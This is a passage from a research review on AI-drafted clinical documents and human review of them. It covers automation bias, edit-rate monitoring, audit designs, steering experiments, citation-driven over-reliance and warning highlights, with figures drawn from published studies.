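Lee's warning needs qualifying, because the summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as "possible" and stated it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. But the researchers had worded every diagnosis they added as a possibility. An error that the signed note states as fact, such as a wrong dose, has no hedge for the summary to keep.

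A diagnosis marked "possible" can still do harm. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were possibilities the record didn't support. Seven of these spread, and five of those seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard quality scores for the summaries showed no detectable difference.

The researchers also padded the record with AI-written summaries of earlier notes or, for comparison, with the same amount of copied human text or boilerplate. When the padding made up half the record, later summaries scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, with AI-written summaries than with copied human text. That difference is about half as large as the variation in scores when the same model summarised the same record again. Having AI reword copied notes had almost no effect, so the problem came from the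 content of the AI summaries rather than from AI wording.

AI notes may be getting longer. Yazdany reports that the average progress note at UCSF grew by about 5%, from 5,683 characters to 5,961. Doctors who leave padding in a draft because it is accurate will have low edit rates, but they may make the record a little harder for the next model to summarise.

### Telling good drafts from absent review

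Bala writes that Davis watches for physicians who stop editing, but Taylor and colleagues only propose doing so. UCSF seems closer to doing it. Its monitoring programme covers automation bias and loss of skill, and Yazdany asks in slides whether physicians' editing of two sections of the note is changing over time.

UCSF researchers have also proposed a monitoring framework. According to Jeong and colleagues, it uses measures of wording, meaning and clinical content to track whether doctors are making meaningful edits, but doesn't identify what they changed. The framework would distinguish the tacrolimus correction from a moved paragraph better than the share edited does. It would still give the same result for a perfect draft and an unread one, since neither has any edits.

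UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* explains how the programme chose its measures for scribes. Panellists scored each measure from 1 to 9, and a measure needed at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. This is a practical way to start, though it could favour edit logs over slower checks such as comparing notes with recordings.

The most direct way to tell whether a doctor who makes few edits is reading the drafts carefully is a random audit against the source. The auditor compares the error rate in the notes she left untouched with the rate in drafts generally. A careful doctor will have edited most of the faulty drafts, so her untouched notes should contain very few errors. If she isn't reading, the two rates will be about the same. Suppose 5% of drafts have a serious error. The chance that 60 unread drafts would all be free of serious errors is less than 5%, so if an auditor checks 60 of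 her untouched notes and finds none, the result is unlikely to be luck.

The audit needs the transcript, the uncorrected draft and the final note, but many clinics delete some of these records. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a study in Melbourne, collected all three.

The hospital also has to define what counts as an error before it starts. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes and found that between 28% and 97% of sampled notes failed, depending on the standard. A hospital that changed its standard between audits could easily mistake the resulting change in failure rate for better or worse reviewing.

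Seeded errors would give faster results. The software could change a dose in an occasional draft, record whether the doctor corrected it, and restore the correct dose before the note reached the patient's record. The errors would have to resemble real ones, unlike the squirrels in Axon's police software. The software would also have to restore the correct dose every time, or the test could harm a patient. Some hospitals may therefore prefer to plant errors only in simulated notes, though doctors may read those more carefully.

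Time per passage is easier to collect. A doctor who signs a 600-word note after ten seconds can't have read it all. A longer time proves much less, because she may have been on the phone. Logging whether she paused on the medication list or replayed part of the recording would help, since both can indicate checking even when she changes nothing.

Police departments that use Draft One can't even count edits unless they have turned on storage of the first draft.

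## Does more steering make the text more reliable?

Edit logs show what users did to the drafts they received, but not whether more control over the writing would have led them to sign a better text. To test that, researchers have to give people the same task with different kinds or amounts of control and compare the results.

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, made this comparison with nine eye surgeons at two branches of Sankara Eye Hospital in India. The surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, which the researchers took from a chatbot for patients. They worked in three ways:

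- They wrote some answers from scratch.
- They edited some drafts by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written these.
- They revised other GPT-4o drafts only by instruction. They couldn't touch the text, but told the system what to change and saw its additions in green and its deletions in red.

For each question, three surgeons each produced a different kind of answer, making 432 answers in all. Two surgeons from another group then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing how it was produced.

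| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| Average time per answer | 52 s | 28 s | 46 s |
| Drafts changed | not applicable | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| Average time when the surgeon changed the draft | not applicable | 50 s | 85 s |

Answers that started from a draft scored better than handwritten ones on accuracy, completeness and harm. The two editing methods scored about the same on accuracy and completeness, but instruction-based answers scored slightly better on harm. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the counts of harmful ratings (7 and 5) are too close to mean much on their own.

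The surgeons who had complete control over the text produced the worst answers, but there are several reasons not to conclude that control makes text less reliable.

### What the ratings compared

The handwritten answers were only about a quarter as long as the others, which put them at a disadvantage on completeness. Length may also have affected the harm scores. One answer that raters considered inaccurate and harmful told a patient that complete bed rest wasn't necessary and that they could resume their daily activities. A longer answer could have included exceptions, such as one surgeon's recommendation to avoid swimming for a month.

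The difference in length also weakened the blinding, because a rater who saw a one-line answer could guess that a person had typed it. Longer answers aren't necessarily better for patients. The surgeons often thought the drafts were too long and might confuse people, but no patients took part in the study. A fairer comparison would have given the surgeons and the software the same target length.

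The surgeons also left most of GPT-4o's drafts unchanged, about 76% in the direct-editing group and 65% in the instruction group. The study therefore mainly compares GPT-4o with surgeons typing short replies, and provides much less evidence about the value of editing. Unlike the Kyoto researchers, Sharma and colleagues didn't have anyone score the drafts before editing, so it's unclear whether the surgeons' changes improved them.

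Going by the published averages, surgeons in the direct-editing group spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, and those in the instruction group spent about 25 seconds. These drafts were around 60 words long. That is enough time to read the question and the draft once, but not to check much.

The drafts that the surgeons left untouched may have needed no correction. Unlike Biro's team, the researchers planted no errors, so nobody knows how many of those drafts were wrong. Across the two editing groups, the surgeons made 27 corrections to wrong or ambiguous statements. One draft advised six hours without food before surgery, which suits a general anaesthetic, but cataract patients usually have a local one and need to fast for only two hours.

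One surgeon told the researchers that he had kept a draft's statement that a patient could wash their hair one week after surgery, although he would have said two. He said he changed drafts only when he strongly disagreed, and left this one because it was "not completely wrong."

The researchers suggest this could be automation bias. It could also be anchoring on the draft, or a reasonable decision to accept a colleague's normal practice, since surgeons differ on these intervals. The ratings can't show which explanation is right, because a rater who also recommends one week would see nothing wrong. But if the hospital's rule were two weeks, a surgeon who knew the right answer would have given the patient the wrong advice.

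A hospital could avoid this problem by putting its own intervals in the system's standing instructions. The experiment did very little steering like this. The prompt didn't mention India, so surgeons had to change dollars to rupees and replace the name of one type of operation with the one their patients would know. They also deleted unnecessary text 63 times. A few lines in the prompt about the country, the hospital's rules and the preferred length might have prevented many of these edits. The study therefore compares ways of repairing lightly steered drafts.

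### How instructions can introduce errors

Sharma and colleagues report that instruction-based answers received the best harm scores, but that instructions also introduced errors. Both can be true because the raters saw only the finished answers. The researchers found five cases in which the system didn't do what the surgeon had asked. When one surgeon told it to remove the third sentence, it deleted the second. Another asked it to remove everything from a certain point about eating, and it removed two more sentences than the surgeon intended.

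Five of the 134 instructions failed, a rate of about 4%. The coloured highlighting usually let the surgeons see what had gone wrong, and they could then go back a version or repeat the request more precisely. Without it, they would have had to compare the old and new answers themselves.

Giving instructions also helped the surgeons in some ways. Several found it hard to fit a new sentence into a draft by hand, whereas the system could find a place for it and adjust the grammar. Nine of the directly edited answers contained informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation, and the researchers found no such problems in the instruction-based ones. The smoother language may have improved the ratings without making the medical advice safer.

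An instruction can also remove an error without providing the right answer. When a patient asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery, the draft wrongly said no. The surgeon editing by hand changed this to say that some steps do use needles. The surgeon giving instructions told the system to remove the first sentence, which got rid of the false statement but left the question without a clear answer.

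Mistakes are harder to notice in longer documents, and they can build up over a series of instructions. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, using pairs of instructions that should cancel out. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference had to come from the editing.

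| Model | Score after 2 instructions | Score after 10 | Score after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

A score of 100 means that the document came back with its content intact. These models, the best of the 19, lost an average of about a quarter of the content over 20 instructions. The errors were few but often severe. Tools for editing files directly didn't help the four models tested with them.

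These results exaggerate the risk for someone who wants to shorten one paragraph, because the tasks involved reorganising whole documents of several thousand words and nobody checked the result between steps. Newer models may also do better. Still, each extra instruction is another chance for the system to change something the user didn't mention. A surgeon can easily check every highlighted change in a 60-word reply, but doing so in a ten-page report takes much longer.

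### Supplying more before the draft

If repairing a draft is risky, the user could instead give the system more input. The closest test of how much this helps is a large study of political writing, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In it, 1,501 British adults expressed each opinion as a rating from 0 to 100, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from just one of these, and the participant could edit the result.

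Other people rated the person's own paragraph and the AI-assisted one without knowing who had written what. The researchers called the difference between these ratings distortion. This table gives the average distortion across 20 scales, such as how confident or extreme the writer seemed.

| What the model received | Average distortion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| A rating of agreement | 10.5 |
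| A list of reasons | 10.2 |
| The full paragraph, to "improve" | 6.0 |
| The full paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.8 |

Giving the model reasons as well as a position made almost no difference to distortion. Distortion fell by roughly half only when writers gave the model a complete paragraph they had already written. Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were small.

Distortion is different from factual error, and it includes changes people wanted, such as seeming clearer. But the AI also made writers sound more confident and more extreme. A similar shift in a clinical note could make a doctor's suspicion read like a finding.

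Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't clearly help. In a follow-up experiment, Röttger and colleagues added 113 words of instructions to do this, but the AI paragraphs still made writers' positions seem 6.2 points more extreme than the writers' own paragraphs did. The gap was 7.4 points without the instructions, and the reduction could be due to chance.

Some clinicians have given the software nearly complete text because they didn't trust it with less. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg, 2025) examines a pilot at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. Ten occupational therapists tried using AI to turn their "scratch notes", the bullet points and reminders they make around a session, into formal clinical notes. They used Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks, then spent another three using a small model trained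 on the centre's past notes.

The therapists worried that the software would invent or misstate things if they gave it only a few words, so many typed something close to the finished note and had the software format it. This often saved them no time. One therapist said that if she was typing the information anyway, she might as well type it in the final format. Another said she gave up on the tool for perhaps 50% to 75% of her notes.

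Even when therapists supplied the facts, the AI sometimes changed or omitted them. One therapist said the software changed "was anxious" to "has anxiety" in a description of a child, which sounds like a diagnosis that occupational therapists can't make. Another listed her recommendations and found that both models had left them out. She also found things that someone had told her written up as her own observations.

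These are complaints from interviews, and nobody counted how often such errors occurred or compared their frequency with the amount of input. The centre's own model was also small, with 8 billion parameters, and was trained to expand brief notes, so it may have handled nearly finished notes poorly. But the examples suggest that a therapist who supplies every fact still has to check that the system kept them all and didn't alter their meaning.

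The evidence is stronger for giving experts more control over a different type of AI system. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025), in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, worked with 74 doctors, nurses and other healthcare workers, some still in training. Their system predicts whether a patient has type 2 diabetes from measurements such as blood glucose and body mass index, and doesn't write text.

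Half of the participants chose for themselves which measurements the model should learn from and which extreme values to exclude. The other half reviewed corrections suggested by software and chose which to apply. In ten minutes, 84% of the first group improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of the second. The first group had to click more, but trust in the system didn't differ significantly between the groups.

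This result favors manual control, but applying it to clinical notes would be a mistake. Bhattacharya and colleagues limit their conclusions to models that sort structured data into categories. Their participants could also retrain the model several times and keep the version that worked best. A doctor who rewrites a sentence gets no accuracy score for judging whether the note has improved.

### How the quality of the draft affects editing

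Some of the most useful evidence on missing content comes from audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. For *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), Do, Mirani and colleagues asked 30 beginners to describe short videos. The participants wrote some descriptions from scratch and produced others by editing weak or strong AI drafts.

The weak drafts came from a simple request to describe each scene. For the strong ones, the designers gave the model professional guidelines, a transcript of the speech and descriptions of earlier scenes, then had it shorten the result to fit pauses in the soundtrack. The strong drafts therefore took much more steering, but the people editing didn't have to provide it.

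On the easier videos, participants took an average of 38 minutes from scratch, 30 with a weak draft and 14 with a strong one. The strong drafts needed far fewer edits. But in a cooking video, both kinds of draft left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder:

| Starting point | Participants who included the baking powder |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 14 of 16 |
| Weak draft | 1 of 6 |
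| Strong draft | 5 of 8 |

Most people noticed the instruction when they had to decide for themselves what to describe. They were much less likely to include it when they started with a weak draft that didn't mention it. Do and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy fixing other problems. A user who has to delete repetition and rewrite bad sentences has less attention left for finding missing facts.

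This is one detail in one video, so it can't establish a general rate. The same weak draft also omitted half a tablespoon of oil, and three of the six people who edited it added the oil. The difference between the strong draft and writing from scratch could be due to chance.

The strong drafts caused a different problem because their errors could be hard to notice. One draft, for an origami video, included an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed a turn of 90 degrees. Only 1 of 13 editors corrected it. The instruction sounded precise and fitted the surrounding text, so an editor had to compare the angle with the video to notice the mistake. Better steering can remove most of the obvious faults in a draft and still leave errors like this one.

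Editors also added errors. One changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup" although the video showed only a red sauce. The participants were beginners at a university, so experienced professionals might do better. But more freedom to change a draft also gives people more chances to introduce errors, which is the *a* in the earlier formula.

### Feeling in control and catching errors

People may feel more in control of a text without being any better at finding what's wrong with it. *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 738 people were asked to write an email requesting a promotion. Some wrote unaided, while the rest received suggestions from GPT-4, written in either a hesitant or a self-assured style, as they typed.

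Both versions had the same controls. Participants could accept a suggestion with a key, ask for another or keep typing. Yet about 61% of those with the hesitant version reported a lot or a great deal of control over the writing process, compared with about 49% of those with the self-assured one. Those with the hesitant version also felt more control over the final message.

Some of that feeling may have been accurate. Suggestions made up an average of 45% of the text in the hesitant group and 55% in the self-assured group, so the hesitant group did write more of their own emails. But Kadoma and colleagues didn't measure errors. A hospital that asked doctors how much control an AI scribe gave them might choose the product with the more modest tone.

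How a system presents its suggestions can change what people do as well as how they feel. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 students revised essays with an AI assistant. For some essays, the assistant attached short comments to exact passages, like comments in Microsoft Word. For others, it answered in a chat window, and students often pasted in large blocks of rewritten text.

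When students worked on grammar, word choice and style, they changed 6.8% of the document with attached comments and 22.5% with chat. They felt more in control with comments (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for chat) but found the work much more mentally demanding (an average of 81 out of 100, compared with 52). When they tried to improve the structure of the argument, the share of the document they changed didn't clearly differ between comments and chat.

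Smaller edits should leave fewer accidental changes to check, which would be useful in a clinical note. But Lou and colleagues didn't measure factual accuracy. They say the quality of the revised essays remained comparable, but they don't report quality ratings to support this.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people rejected bad suggestions. Students on a data science course wrote short proposals, and each received eight suggested revisions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed, such as one that recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The system then applied the suggestions each student accepted.

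One group had to accept or reject each of the eight suggestions separately. A second group also had to write a brief reason for each decision. A third could accept all eight at once.

| | All at once | One by one | One by one, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who accepted all eight | 32% | 31% | 16% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | not measured | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | not measured | 81% | 86% |

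Choosing one by one gave students more control, but they were about as likely to accept everything as students who could do so with a single click. Having to write a reason made much more difference. It reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions without reducing acceptance of sound ones. (A software fault stopped students in the third group from selecting several suggestions, so the researchers could use only their first choice.)

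The students who wrote reasons also took much longer. Among those who didn't accept everything, the median time was about five minutes with reasons and two without. Perhaps the extra time helped more than the reasons, many of which were as vague as "worth adding". Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show why requiring reasons helped. Even when they had to give reasons, students accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions.

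### Is there a best amount of steering?

No published study seems to have varied how much professionals steer an AI-drafted high-stakes document and then counted the factual errors left in the approved text. Röttger and colleagues varied the amount of input but measured readers' impressions. Tao and colleagues counted flawed suggestions, but they used student proposals and varied how students decided on suggestions while keeping the number of suggestions the same.

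Two other recent studies come close to answering this question. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways of making users think harder about the plans an AI system proposed before drafting. The plans contained planted errors, but the experiment left out errors that might arise when the system turned a plan into text. *From Use to Oversight* (2026) counted mistakes in finished cover letters, but only in grammar, punctuation and spelling. People who understood the assistant in terms of how it worked left more of these mistakes than people who understood it in terms of what it could do.

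In medicine, the Aachen experiment with chest X-ray forms probably comes closest to testing this. It changed who filled in the findings first and measured agreement with experts, but its readers chose grades for eight fields, and the AI-assisted method didn't produce prose.

A direct experiment would give doctors the same recorded visits and the same model, but vary how much they had to supply before the model drafted the note. Independent reviewers would count invented, missing and distorted facts in the approved notes. The researchers would need to fix the total time per note, because a group that steered more might otherwise do better just by spending longer.

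A doctor who spends a minute steering has a minute less to read the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that she has three minutes per note. As before, *d* is the share of drafts with a serious error, and *m* is the share of those that she misses.

| Time spent steering | Time left for reading | *d* | *m* | Notes with an error from the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 minutes | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
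| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 4% | 60% | 2.4% |
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 3% | 90% | 2.7% |

The first minute of steering prevents many errors, so it's worth the lost reading time. The doctor would do better to spend the second minute checking, since more steering would prevent few errors. With different numbers, the best choice could be no steering at all or as much as possible. Nobody has measured these numbers for a real clinic, so there is no good evidence that one amount of steering is best for every document.

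The best amount of steering probably depends on who has the necessary facts. If only the expert knows something, such as what a therapist saw in a classroom, she has to supply it at some stage. Taking a few seconds to do so before the draft is probably worthwhile, since the finished text may contain nothing to remind her of it.

A summary of a long hospital stay is different, because the facts are already in the record. The doctor may do better to steer the format and priorities but let the software search the whole record, so that it can still raise something she overlooked, as the Stanford draft did with the anaemia. Before she sees the draft, she could list the few facts it must include, which might reduce the risk that she overlooks what it omits.

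Some facts are the same for every patient, like a hospital's advice on washing hair after cataract surgery. Someone can check these once and put them in the standing instructions. But a mistake there would reach every patient, so the hospital would need to test the instructions before using them and again when the model changed.

The type of correction also matters. To fix a wrong dose, a doctor can type the right number and leave every other sentence alone. Instructions to the AI are more useful for changes that affect many sentences, such as shortening a history or putting a reply into plainer language. If she uses them on a document she has already checked, the system should show her every change, and she should read each one before signing.

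## Do source links, training and warnings improve review?

A doctor still has to read the draft before signing it, however much she steers the AI. Hospitals can try to make this review more effective by linking statements to their sources, training reviewers, warning them, or making them complete a step before they sign. Most experiments on these remedies involve diagnostic advice, in which a physician considers a case, sees an AI system's answer and decides whether to accept it.

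Some of the results should apply to drafted documents, because a doctor reading a draft must also decide whether to believe a fluent statement that may be wrong. But diagnostic advice is usually a single answer, whereas a note contains dozens of statements. A note can also leave out a fact, which gives the doctor no statement to disagree with, as wrong advice would.

Source links have one advantage in checking clinical notes over checking diagnoses, because a note mostly records what happened and a source can prove that. A textbook passage about rashes can't settle which rash a patient has, but if the doctor said "five milligrams" on the recording, a link to her words settles whether the note has the right dose.

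### When a citation seems to support wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin conditions and cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own.

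The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. This table covers cases in which only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

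The rows correspond to Schemmer and colleagues' relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Physicians nearly always resisted wrong advice that had no apparent support, but when it did, they gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. They kept the right answer in the other 8 (34.8%), but the counts are so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 53%.

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, believing it was usually sensible. CORA was right in 84% of the 144 such cases in the table, compared with 67% of the other 75. Physicians gained 93 correct answers in the supported cases and lost 15. But in those cases they switched almost as often when CORA was wrong (65%) as when it was right (77%). Supportive citations made physicians more willing to follow CORA, but not much better at recognizing when it was wrong.

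Chanda and colleagues think the problem is that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. For example, a passage may say that a cream treats rosacea without showing that it's the best choice for the patient in the question. A reader who checks only whether the passage is relevant will accept it as support for the answer.

The study had no condition without citations, so it can't show that citations caused either the improvement or the mistakes. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who found the answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously, so the ratings may overstate how well the passages support the answer.

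Rereading the question seems to have done little by itself to help the physicians. In the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician ended with the right answer, although CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged some of them from reconsidering.

Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong advice with passages that support it, passages that only match its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages. They also cite earlier research in which even randomly chosen citations increased non-experts' trust in AI answers.

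*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested AI-written patient summaries, which are closer to a drafted document. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. They had the medical record for every patient and, for some, also a summary with its source notes listed at the bottom.

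When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of questions. Their accuracy was 86.7% with summaries and 88.1% without. They took 9.5 minutes per patient with summaries and 10.3 without, but either difference could be due to chance. They said they valued the references, though one suggestion was to show each source on hover so readers wouldn't have to scroll to the bottom. Verma and colleagues didn't test summaries without references, so it's unclear whether the references led anyone to check more or just made the summary seem safer to use.

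Reviewers need access to the source. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians who reviewed text without its source document caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions.

### Twenty hours of training

Hospitals often plan to train staff to use AI critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

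In the study, which ran from June to August 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and conventional sources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, they inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Assessors who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the reasoning behind them and the proposed next steps.

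| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap in the main score was 14 percentage points, averaged across all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

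These results show that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after a 20-hour course. Every participant had taken the course, so we can't tell whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly, or much worse.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so the size of the harm is hard to judge. The physicians who received good advice may have scored above their usual level. Part of the gap could therefore come from good advice helping one group, rather than from errors harming the other. In an October 2026 review, Sánchez treats evidence from trials that lack a necessary comparison as a signal that needs further testing.

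Sánchez also points out that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at reducing bias has had mixed results.

Seeing the software make errors might teach people more than a general course. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey published in October 2026, found that clinicians who used generative AI for documentation checked an average of 70% of what it drafted. They checked more if they had seen it make errors and less if they trusted it more. But clinicians who check carefully also find more errors, so the survey can't show whether seeing errors led them to check more. It also can't show whether experienced users could reasonably skim the unchecked 30%.

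A hospital could test this fairly easily. It could show half of its new users real errors from the product they are about to use, give the other half a general course of the same length, and compare how many planted errors each group misses a month later.

### Does experience protect reviewers?

Experts should be better than beginners at rejecting bad advice. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this in an experiment published before most doctors had used a language model at work. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system.

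The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

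Experience mattered much more when the suggestions were wrong than when they were right, in which case the three groups did about equally well. A hospital that measured only average performance might miss this difference. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. They would probably have made some of these mistakes unaided, but the experiment can't show how many because the radiologists saw a suggestion every time.

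A more recent simulation, reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), found a larger benefit from experience. Trainees at two levels assessed written descriptions of breast-imaging cases with AI risk estimates. The odds of automation bias among the more senior trainees were about a tenth of the odds among the junior trainees. The study included only about 20 trainees, and its researchers want larger trials to confirm the result.

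Experience may help less with a drafted note. A senior doctor is more likely to notice an implausible dose or a diagnosis that doesn't fit. But if the draft says that a patient's dizziness began two weeks ago and the patient said two months, the doctor has to remember the conversation or check the recording to catch the mistake.

### Telling editors that AI wrote the text

Labelling a draft as AI-written costs almost nothing, but it made little difference in Hazra and colleagues' experiment with scientific abstracts.

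Hazra and colleagues report that editors changed an average of 245 characters in AI-written abstracts when they didn't know the source and 211 when they did. Reviewers accepted 70.6% of the edited abstracts in the first group and 77.3% in the second. Both differences could be due to chance. The amount of editing gave no sign that knowing the source made editors much more suspicious of AI text.

The label may have changed the kinds of edits people made. Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, analysed the keystrokes from the same experiment. Among editors with at least a master's degree, the label was associated with a drop of 16 percentage points in the share of editing that restructured sentences or longer passages, and a rise of 19 points in the share that replaced words or phrases. Editors with less education showed no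 such shift.

Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text, which made editors unwilling to put effort into reworking it. Whatever the reason, doctors who responded the same way might correct a wrong dose, which only requires replacing a number, but neglect a confused history of an illness, which can require rewriting a paragraph. This is a guess, because neither analysis counted factual errors.

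Labels can also help later readers, such as a judge weighing a police report, even if they make no difference to the officer who edits it.

### Warnings about particular passages

Telling people that a system makes mistakes may be too general to help. Students in Skitka's study followed most of their monitoring aid's wrong directives despite such a warning. A warning that marks a suspicious sentence at least shows the reader where to look.

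Researchers at MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested such markings on AI-drafted business documents. The 140 participants, a figure given by Chakraborty (2024), in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, worked for Accenture and had to produce two summaries of company profiles. As Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, describes it, the software used three colours:

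- Orange marked statements that might be untrue.
- Blue listed information from the user's prompt that the draft had left out.
- Purple marked text that matched the prompt, internal databases or public information.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see all three colours, two of them or none. People who saw warnings about errors and omissions found more of both than people who saw no markings, and MIT Sloan reports that they didn't take significantly longer. People who also saw the correct passages marked did take significantly longer. Marking correct text seems to have given them more to read without showing them more problems.

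This is one of the few experiments on drafted documents, and the blue list directly addressed missing content. But it could only list things the user had put in the prompt, whereas an ambient scribe would have to identify which parts of a conversation mattered. The participants were also writing business summaries for a company that sells AI services and helped run the study.

People who saw the warnings were no more likely than the others to say their accuracy had improved. Stackpole reports that Renée Gosline of MIT, who led the research, interprets this as overconfidence. The result also means that a hospital can't rely on doctors to say whether a warning helped them.

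Real warnings also produce false alarms. Bedi and colleagues built software that lets a hospital choose what share of summaries it will tolerate containing an unflagged invented sentence, then uses past examples to find the threshold that meets this target with the fewest flags. With the target at 15%, the software flagged an average of 3.7 sentences per summary of a doctor-patient conversation and caught 87.5% of the invented ones.

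Only about 4.4% of the sentences in these summaries were invented, so going by Bedi and colleagues' figures, roughly seven in ten flags were on sentences that the source supported. A hospital could set a stricter target, but its doctors would then have to check more flags.

False alarms also become a larger share of all warnings as drafts improve. Fox and colleagues' more sensitive method caught 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. This table applies those rates to 1,000 notes. The numbers of incomplete notes are invented.

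| Incomplete notes per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 66 | 51 | 56% |
| 50 | 18 | 59 | 23% |
| 10 | 4 | 61 | 6% |

In the last row, a doctor would have to review about 16 flagged notes to find one that was incomplete. She might reasonably stop reviewing them, even though the checker was as accurate as before. To keep warnings useful, a vendor that improves its drafts also has to improve its checker.

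These rates come from notes in which the researchers planted the errors. When Fox and colleagues ran their checkers on notes from commercial scribes, both detection and false alarms rose steeply. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that their review had missed. A hospital would therefore need to measure false alarms on its own notes to estimate how much work the warnings would create.

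### Making people answer first

Reviewers can ignore the remedies discussed so far, but they have to complete a forced step before continuing. There is some reason to think they need one. In the mammography experiment, radiologists found fewer cancers when the AI had missed them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking also showed their eyes settled on the cancers less often and for less time when the AI gave no warning.

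Reviewers can be required to record their own view before seeing the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of this order with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Some saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, while the rest worked alone first and then saw the AI's. In both groups, the AI also wrote a comparison of the two opinions.

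| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 s | 688 s |

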